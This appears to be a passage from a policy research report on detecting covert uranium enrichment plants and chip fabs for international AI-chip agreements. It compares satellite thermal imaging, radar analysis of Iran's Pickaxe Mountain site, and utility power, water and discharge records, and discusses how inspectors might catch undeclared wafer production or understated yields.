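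Ten pixels is a rule of thumb, and each of the Portsmouth buildings he considered fell slightly short of it. The smallest diffusion plant, at Lanzhou in China, covered about six Landsat-5 pixels, and he called it "barely visible".

The table applies his test to the reference plants. Landsat 8 and 9 represent the free public satellites. The 3.5-metre column represents HotSat-1, which the British company SatVu launched in 2023. It failed within months but showed that a small commercial satellite could take thermal images that sharp. For the fabs, the smaller number is for the cleanroom alone, and the larger is based on the assumption that a quarter of the total floor area lies under the main roof.

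| Plant and visible roof | 100 m pixels (Landsat 8 and 9) | 30 m pixels (Bernstein's requirement) | 3.5 m pixels (HotSat-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-centrifuge plant, 500–1,100 m² | 0.05–0.1 | 0.6–1.2 | 41–90 |
| Fordow, largest surface building, 5,500 m² | 0.6 | 6 | 450 |
| Small fab, 7,000–9,500 m² | 0.7–1 | 8–11 | 570–780 |
| First Arizona fab, 58,000–79,000 m² | 6–8 | 64–88 | 4,700–6,400 |

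No plant passes with the public satellites, though the Arizona fab comes about as close as Lanzhou did. The 1,000-centrifuge plant also fails at 30 metres, the sharpness that Bernstein thought would bring centrifuge plants within reach, because he had commercial plants in mind. At 100 metres, the roof's warmth would mix with that of the surrounding ground:

apparent rise = true rise × roof area ÷ pixel area.

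A 500-square-metre roof that was 10 °C warmer than expected would raise its pixel's temperature by 0.5 °C. Neighbouring fields can differ by more than that.

At 3.5 metres, all four plants easily cover enough pixels, but a warm roof doesn't necessarily identify a centrifuge plant. If a centrifuge hall is at 25 °C on a 4 °C day, the quarter rule gives a roof about 5 °C warmer than the air, and a heated warehouse with the same roof would be about as warm. Portsmouth released roughly 6,300 watts per square metre of roof, while the 1,000-centrifuge plant would release about 400, much of it through ventilation. A sharper satellite would detect the plant's roof but could not distinguish it from thousands of others that look the same.

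Fordow's hall would not show in a thermal image, because heat takes about 200 years to cross 80 metres of rock. That estimate is the square of the distance divided by the rock's thermal diffusivity, which is around one square millimetre per second. The plant's heat had to leave with its air or through its chillers, so an image might record a warm shaft or a busy utility building.

Fabs produce far more heat per square metre, about 2,000 watts, but little of it reaches the roof. A cleanroom stays at around 21 °C whatever the weather, and most of the waste heat leaves through cooling towers. Optical images of these towers may be more useful than thermal ones. Zhang and von Hippel found vapour plumes at Soviet reactor towers in a 1971 American spy-satellite image with pixels of about 1.8 metres, and concluded that one-metre commercial images would show such plumes too. A fab's towers are much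 smaller than a reactor's, and their plumes would often vanish quickly in dry desert air, but a regular plume on cold mornings would be reasonable evidence that the cooling plant was working.

Heat would be poor evidence of production, because the small fab would give off nearly as much when idle as when running. A finished fab may also have no tools inside, as was the case with TSMC's second Arizona building in January 2026, and their absence would be hard to see from above.

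Analysts have had more success showing that a plant is not running. At Natanz, Israeli strikes destroyed the main power supply and the backup generators. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that Iran had not replaced them and took this as a sign that enrichment had stopped. Albright and his colleagues added that Iran had scattered at least 19 chillers around the site, presumably to protect them, which it could not have done if the halls had needed cooling. At Fordow, the tunnel entrances were still full of soil in November 2025. Such evidence is strong because no plant can run without power, cooling or a way in. The reverse inference is much weaker, because a site with all three could be a running plant, an unfinished one or something else entirely.

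### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain, two kilometres south of the Natanz plant, is a test of all three questions. Iran announced in 2020 that it would build an underground centrifuge assembly plant near Natanz, after apparent sabotage destroyed the one on the surface. Digging was under way by 2021. The mountain is about 650 metres higher than the one above Fordow. According to the German broadcaster DW, the IAEA's director general has repeatedly said that Iran has never let inspectors in.

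The existence of Iran's Pickaxe Mountain site is undisputed. UNB's *Pickaxe Mountain*, which carries an Associated Press report, describes four entrances, each 6 metres wide and 8 metres tall, and large mounds of excavated rock. Experts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies used the mounds and other satellite data to estimate a depth of 80 to 100 metres. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) casts doubt on inferring depth from the mounds. The volume of rock shows how much Iran dug out but not how deep it dug, since a tunnel that slopes down produces as much rock as a level one of the same size.

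For the same study, CSIS compared six years of radar images. Undisturbed desert reflects little of the radar pulse and looks dark, while walls, vehicles and hard road surfaces look bright, so changes in brightness indicate activity. Heavy construction lasted until April 2024, and a quieter period followed. From January 2026 the radar recorded more road activity than at any time before. Sharper optical images from July and August showed that Iran had laid new concrete on the roads and entrances and was removing the heaps of rock. CSIS concluded that work had probably moved from digging to fitting out the interior.

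The purpose is much less clear. CSIS lists three possibilities: the assembly plant Iran announced, an enrichment plant, or a new site for other weapons-related work. According to DW, The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that Israeli intelligence believed Iran might have moved thousands of centrifuges there. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this from its images.

Albright and colleagues note that the Institute for Science and International Security had judged the halls large enough for an enrichment plant, based on their estimated size. But in a February 2026 report that The Jerusalem Post quotes at length, the institute could see only one probable ventilation shaft and some partly underground power lines, and it doubted that these were enough for enrichment.

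The power lines are weak evidence. Fordow's 3,000 machines needed about 0.6 MW, and an ordinary medium-voltage line, like one supplying a small town, can carry 5 MW or more. Even if each centrifuge needed 400 watts including its share of the services, which is twice Habib's figure, 5 MW would run 12,500 of them. Cables also run underground at this site, and an analyst cannot tell a cable's capacity from its trench.

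Ventilation is a better argument, though not a decisive one. The airflow needed to remove heat is

airflow = heat ÷ (density of air × specific heat × temperature rise).

Air that warms by 10 °C would have to flow at 50 cubic metres per second to carry off 0.6 MW of heat. In a shaft 3 metres across, that is a speed of about 7 metres per second, a moderate breeze. One shaft could therefore serve a plant the size of Fordow, which had two. The tunnels can also carry air, since each entrance has an area of nearly 50 square metres. But a plant on the scale once planned for Natanz, with a load of about 10 MW, would need either many shafts or a large bank of chillers, and either would be hard to miss.

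The institute's doubt is therefore well founded for a large plant but much weaker for a small one. A small plant is arguably the greater worry, because Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the June 2025 war. Enriching it to weapons grade takes far less separative work, and so fewer machines, than starting from natural uranium.

The absence of chillers and backup generators would be stronger evidence than thin power lines. Fordow had transformers and chillers in a surface building two years before it began enriching uranium. But Pickaxe Mountain was still under construction, and Iran could have put such equipment inside the mountain or left it until last. The February evidence is much more useful for judging whether the site was ready then, which the institute also doubted because of the heavy machinery around it, than for judging what Iran intends to do there.

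The two groups also reported different vehicles at the site. In February the institute noted smaller and closed-roof vehicles near the entrances and thought Iran might be fitting out the interior. CSIS, using images from the summer, reported only construction traffic. It took this, along with the continuing work and unchanged security, as a reason to doubt that the site could enrich uranium yet. The reports may differ only because the images were taken on different days. CSIS wrote that it would need to study daily activity to learn the site's normal pattern.

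## Judging what utility records would show

The company that laid the underground power lines at Pickaxe Mountain presumably has a record of their capacity, which analysts cannot determine from images. In a closed state, however, the people who hold such records usually answer to the government under suspicion.

### The records a fab creates

A large customer appears in public records early because the utility has to plan for it. In January 2021, at least two months before construction started at TSMC's Arizona site, APS hired a consultancy to assess the environmental effects of moving a high-voltage line there. A state committee held three days of hearings that July and voted 10–0 in favour, and the state utility regulator approved the project in September. APS's project page, *Biscuit Flats Project*, describes the purpose as serving "a major planned advanced semiconductor manufacturing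 plant" and lists hearing transcripts and maps.

One request in those files points to a fab, since a data centre would have little reason to make it. The chip company said its process was highly sensitive to overhead lines and asked APS to move three to four miles of existing line about half a mile north, at the company's expense. APS does not explain the sensitivity, but a likely reason is that the magnetic field around a line can disturb the electron beams that fabs use to inspect wafers.

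Land purchases also leave records. Construction Reporter's *Arizona Public Service Preparing to Build Huge Substation* reports that APS paid $25 million for just under 55 acres (22 hectares) near the fab, for a substation that would support TSMC's expansion.

The other records concern what flows through the site. A city has to allocate the water, an environmental agency or sewer authority has to permit the discharge, and a gas company has to supply the nitrogen. In Arizona, Linde agreed to build plants on the site for nitrogen, oxygen and argon. Phoenix Business Journal's *Utility company makes progress on infrastructure for Taiwan Semiconductor project* puts Linde's investment at about $600 million. Companies announce deals of that size because shareholders want to know about them, but the contracts stay private.

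### Who can see them

The table describes general practice, and there are many exceptions.

| Record | Usual holder | United States | Taiwan | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a grid connection | Utility or grid operator | Private, though totals are often public | Private | Mostly private, though totals are often public |
| New lines and substations | Regulator or planning authority | Public, often with hearings | Public if the project needs an environmental review | Public if the project needs an environmental review |
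| One customer's hourly load | Utility | Private | Private | Private |
| Water allocation | City or water agency | Often public | Planned amounts appear in environmental reviews | Varies by country |
| Discharge permit | Environmental agency or sewer authority | Public | Public | Public |
| Industrial gas contract | The two companies | Private | Private | Private |

It is generally easier to find out what a plant discharges than what it consumes, because the law gives neighbours a right to know about pollution. In the US, a company cannot treat data on its wastewater discharges as a trade secret, and in the EU, an authority cannot cite commercial secrecy to refuse a request for information about emissions into the environment.

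The most revealing record, the hourly load of a single customer, is private everywhere in the table. Companies such as TSMC publish their annual electricity use, but these totals usually cover many plants. EU rules against market manipulation can require very large consumers to publish events that might move energy prices, such as a long outage. The threshold is a capacity to use 600 million kWh a year. A fab like Arizona's, at about 1,040 million, would be above it, and the small fab, at 123 million, would be well below.

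How much information is public also depends on the authority. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Meeting Schedule* lists hearings on new power lines with a case number, the route and a map. One entry describes a solar company's plan for a 230-kilovolt line up to eleven miles long and names the substation where it would end. Anyone could search such a calendar for large new customers.

Public records can make a declared enrichment plant more transparent than a fab. The water and waste figures for the New Mexico plant come from its federal licence application and a state discharge permit, while the equivalent figures for TSMC's fab come mostly from the company.

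An outside inspector would have no right to these records in a closed state. The IAEA's usual powers cover nuclear material and the sites that handle it, not a country's electricity bills, so a treaty on AI chips would have to create that right. Without such a treaty, a foreign government could rely on published national totals, satellite images of power lines, or spies.

Even with a right of access, the inspector would receive records that the suspected government could have altered. One check is to compare the power that enters the grid with the power that customers buy:

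unexplained power = generation − metered sales − expected losses.

Suppose a grid carries 8,300 MW and loses 5% of it, or 415 MW, in its wires and transformers. If an inspector's estimate of those losses could be off by a tenth, or about 40 MW, an unrecorded load of 119 MW would stand out, but one of 14 MW would not. At a single substation supplying 50 MW, the same calculation gives an uncertainty of only 0.25 MW, so the 14 MW fab would be obvious. Figures for each substation would therefore be much more useful to inspectors than national ones, but a government would be more reluctant to provide them.

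### The four plants as customers

In June 2026, Axios' *Arizona is booming. Its power grid is sweating* (2026) reported that APS runs about 8.3 gigawatts (8,300 MW) of power and that companies are asking it for nearly 17 gigawatts more. If the first Arizona fab drew the full 200 MW that APS planned for, its share would be

200 ÷ 8,300 ≈ 2.4%.

The large fab's demand would be about 1.2% of the new requests, and the small fab's 14 MW would be less than 0.1%. APS would know about either customer, but a request from the small fab would look routine.

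Phoenix's water records show a similar pattern. According to the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism, the city has access to 186,557 acre-feet of Colorado River water a year and stores about 60,000 of it underground because it does not yet need it. The first fab takes in roughly 1,900 to 2,500 acre-feet, about 1% of the entitlement and 3% to 4% of the surplus. The full site is projected to need 35,000 to 40,000 acre-feet before recycling, more than half of the surplus, which helps explain why the project's water became a public issue.

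| Plant | Average load | AI data centre with the same load | Share of Phoenix's Colorado River water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-centrifuge plant | 0.2 MW | About 200 H100s | 0.001–0.003% |
| Fordow | 0.6 MW | About 600 H100s | 0.002–0.008% |
| Small leading-edge fab | 14 MW | About 14,000 H100s | 0.1–0.3% |
| First TSMC Arizona fab | 119 MW | 90,000–120,000 H100s | 1.0–1.3% |

The third column uses two estimates for whole data centres: 10 MW for 10,000 H100s (Koopmanschap and Barten) and 130 MW for 100,000 (Scher and Thiergart).

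Water intake per hectare is more distinctive than total intake. Cynthia Campbell, who managed Phoenix's water resources, said a chipmaker uses far more water per acre than anything the city had seen. If the first fab occupies about 15 hectares, it takes in about 420 to 550 cubic metres per hectare each day. A housing estate with 12 homes per hectare would take in about 10 cubic metres.

### Why Fordow disappears

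Fordow lies near the city of Qom, whose province has around 1.3 million people. Iran's peak demand is roughly 80,000 MW for about 90 million people, so the province's proportional share would be about 1,150 MW. Fordow's 0.6 MW would be about 0.05% of that. One extra degree of heat can raise demand in a hot region by tens of megawatts, so nobody could detect the plant in regional figures.

A centrifuge plant's own meter readings would not identify it either. Centrifuges run day and night, so their load is flat, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten list many ordinary customers with a continuous load of around 1 MW, including large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. At 0.1 MW, the United States has millions of comparable customers. Fordow and the 1,000-centrifuge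 plant both fall between these two sizes.

Water records would be even less useful for identifying an enrichment plant. At 10 to 50 cubic metres a day, Fordow would use about as much water as 12 to 60 Phoenix homes. An enrichment plant's most distinctive input is uranium hexafluoride, which no utility supplies.

A meter could still be useful at a site that inspectors already suspected. A steady half-megawatt load at a tunnel that a government described as empty would need explaining. Without a suspected site, the plant is hard to find in the records because inspectors would not know which of many thousands of accounts to check.

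### Data centres as false alarms

Until recently, a new customer asking for 100 MW or more was probably a smelter, a mine, a steelworks or a large chemical plant. Data centre developers now routinely ask for that much, and one data centre proposed in Arizona would draw 3,000 MW. A utility file that gives only the size of the load is therefore weak evidence of a fab.

The shape of the load doesn't help much. According to Phoenix Business Journal, TSMC's fab is on a tariff that APS first used for data centres. Customers qualify by keeping their load factor at 92% or more:

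load factor = average load ÷ peak load.

If the fab averages 119 MW and meets this minimum, its peak is at most about 129 MW. The 200 MW in APS's plans would then include a large margin. Such a flat daily load curve could equally come from a data centre. AI training can make a data centre's power draw jump within seconds, which might distinguish it from a fab, but hourly records average out those jumps.

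Adding water to the comparison helps, but only under some conditions. Removing the heat from one kilowatt-hour by evaporation takes about 1.5 litres of water. A data centre with cooling towers also drains off salty water, perhaps a fifth to a third of its intake, so it takes in 1.8 to 2.2 litres per kilowatt-hour. A data centre cooled entirely by outdoor fans takes in almost none. A fab needs water for rinsing as well as for cooling.

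| Site | Water taken in per kWh | Share of intake discharged |
|---|---|---|
| First Arizona fab, 65% recycling | 2.2–2.9 litres | About half to 60% |
| First Arizona fab, 90% recycling | 1.6 litres | About a third |
| Data centre with cooling towers | 1.8–2.2 litres | A fifth to a third |
| Data centre cooled by outdoor fans | Close to zero | Close to zero |

A steady load with heavy water use rules out a data centre that uses outdoor fans, and a large discharge makes a fab more likely than a data centre with cooling towers. But a fab that reached TSMC's 90% goal would look nearly the same as a data centre with cooling towers on both measures. Seasonal changes in water use might distinguish them, because cooling towers evaporate less in winter while wafers need the same rinsing all year.

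The contents of the wastewater are better evidence. Large quantities of fluoride and ammonia would be hard to explain at a data centre, and so would a nitrogen plant next door. A display factory could have all three, so these records would narrow the possibilities but not confirm that the site is a chip fab.

False alarms would be a serious problem in any wide search, because data centres far outnumber advanced fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which they consider an undercount. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Even if load and water records together ruled out 95% of the data centres, 17 to 66 would remain. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, which average 75 MW each and run steadily.

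### What the AI-verification proposals say

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026 and found that five included power monitoring and three included fab inspections. They classify power monitoring as a way to find hidden stocks of chips, and fab inspections as a way to keep new chips under control. In their own analysis of power records, they mention fabs only in a list of ordinary industrial customers, along with smelters and paper mills, that could be confused with a data centre.

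*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes the same division. It would use power data to find data centres, and suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre. It also argues that electricity data are less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier to share. A separate article covers fabs. Under that article, an international body would track AI chips from fabrication to installation, and production would stop at any plant where tracking was not possible.

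Scher and Thiergart likewise propose analysing power grids to find data centres, and rely on satellites, registration and physical inspection for fabs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating a data centre's computing from its energy use, with grid data obtained through espionage or measuring devices. Wasil and colleagues point to economists who have used electricity consumption to question China's reported growth. For fabs, they suggest that inspectors estimate maximum output from floor area or the number of lithography machines.

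That limit would be loose for a small fab that starts only 1,000 wafers a month. At the Arizona fab's ratio of output to cleanroom area, 7,000 square metres could handle about 2,400 to 3,400 wafers a month, and a single EUV machine could handle 5,000.

Other proposals use power measurements only at sites that inspectors already know. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose sensors inside data centres to check that declared computing accounts for the power used. Baker (2023) suggested instruments on a fab's machines or power systems to monitor production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes electricity monitoring, which could confirm that a fab had shut down completely, but the small fab would draw about as much power idle with its machines ready as it would when running.

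None of these works proposes searching the grid for a hidden fab, and there is good reason to search for data centres first, because the fab's chips would use far more power than the fab itself. The small fab would make about 209,000 accelerators a year. Scher and Thiergart's estimate uses 1.3 kilowatts for each H100, though newer chips draw more. At 1.3 kilowatts each, running one year's output would take about 270 MW, nearly 20 times the fab's own load.

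The advantage reverses when a violation needs few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even if covert fabs become feasible, they will be larger and easier to detect than the data centres that inspectors must find at the same threshold. Whether the fab also uses more electricity depends on the threshold. The 43,000 B200s that reach 10^20 operations a second would need at least 56 MW, four times as much as the small fab. The 4,300 that reach 10^19 would need about 6 MW, less than half the fab's load. A data centre would use as much electricity as the fab at roughly 10,000 accelerators.

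### Where the records mislead

Utility records cover only what a utility supplies, so a site that generates its own power may barely appear in them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generation could make this normal. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state could in principle power a large plant without using its public grid. It would then have to explain the power station, and the fuel deliveries if the station burned gas or oil.

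In shared industrial parks, the records may be complete but cover several companies. Taiwan's science parks treat wastewater centrally, so the discharge from a park combines wastewater from different companies. TSMC wanted a similar cluster in Arizona, with suppliers and support services close by. The planned substation described by Construction Reporter is meant for TSMC and particularly for Halo Vista, a development with some 30 million square feet of industrial, office and retail space, so its capacity would not show how much power the fab uses. A gas supplier with its own meter makes the fab's demand look too low, because part of that demand is recorded on the supplier's account.

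Changes in recycling make water records misleading over time. If the first Arizona fab had a recycling rate of 90% instead of 65%, it would take in about 27% to 45% less water. An inspector who saw only the city's meter might conclude that production had fallen by the same percentage.

### Extra production inside a declared fab

Suppose the first Arizona fab had spare capacity and secretly started 1,000 more wafers a month than it reported, as many as the small fab starts. The extra wafers would add about 2.3 MW, the part of the small fab's load that depends on output, or about 2% of the Arizona fab's 119 MW. The energy a fab uses per wafer can fall by roughly a tenth a year as the process matures, so about two months of ordinary improvement would offset the increase.

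The water meter would be slightly more sensitive. At 2,200 to 3,000 gallons per wafer, the hidden wafers would add 72,000 to 99,000 gallons a day, or 3% to 6% of the fab's intake. Small changes in the recycling rate could still hide this increase.

Baker's instruments would work better on individual machines than on the whole site. A machine's power draw changes as it processes each wafer, so a meter on that machine could in principle count wafers, which a site meter cannot do. Baker also suggests monitoring the fab's purchases of materials, inspecting it for undeclared machines and checking its design for secret rooms. Blank wafers are especially useful to track because the number a fab buys should match the number it starts.

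A fab's operator could also report every wafer truthfully but understate how many of the dies work. If the operator declared a yield of 50% when the true figure was 60%, it could divert a sixth of the good dies. If the first Arizona fab made only B200s, a sixth of its good dies would be enough for about 700,000 accelerators a year, more than three times the small fab's output. The fab would use the same amount of electricity, water and gas as if the operator had declared the true yield.

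Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of nuclear material from a site under full IAEA safeguards. IAEA inspectors can measure how much uranium enters and leaves an enrichment plant, but weighing the dies at a fab would not distinguish working ones from faulty ones. Inspectors at a fab would need to test a sample of the dies the owner called scrap and watch the exits for undeclared shipments, as Baker proposes.
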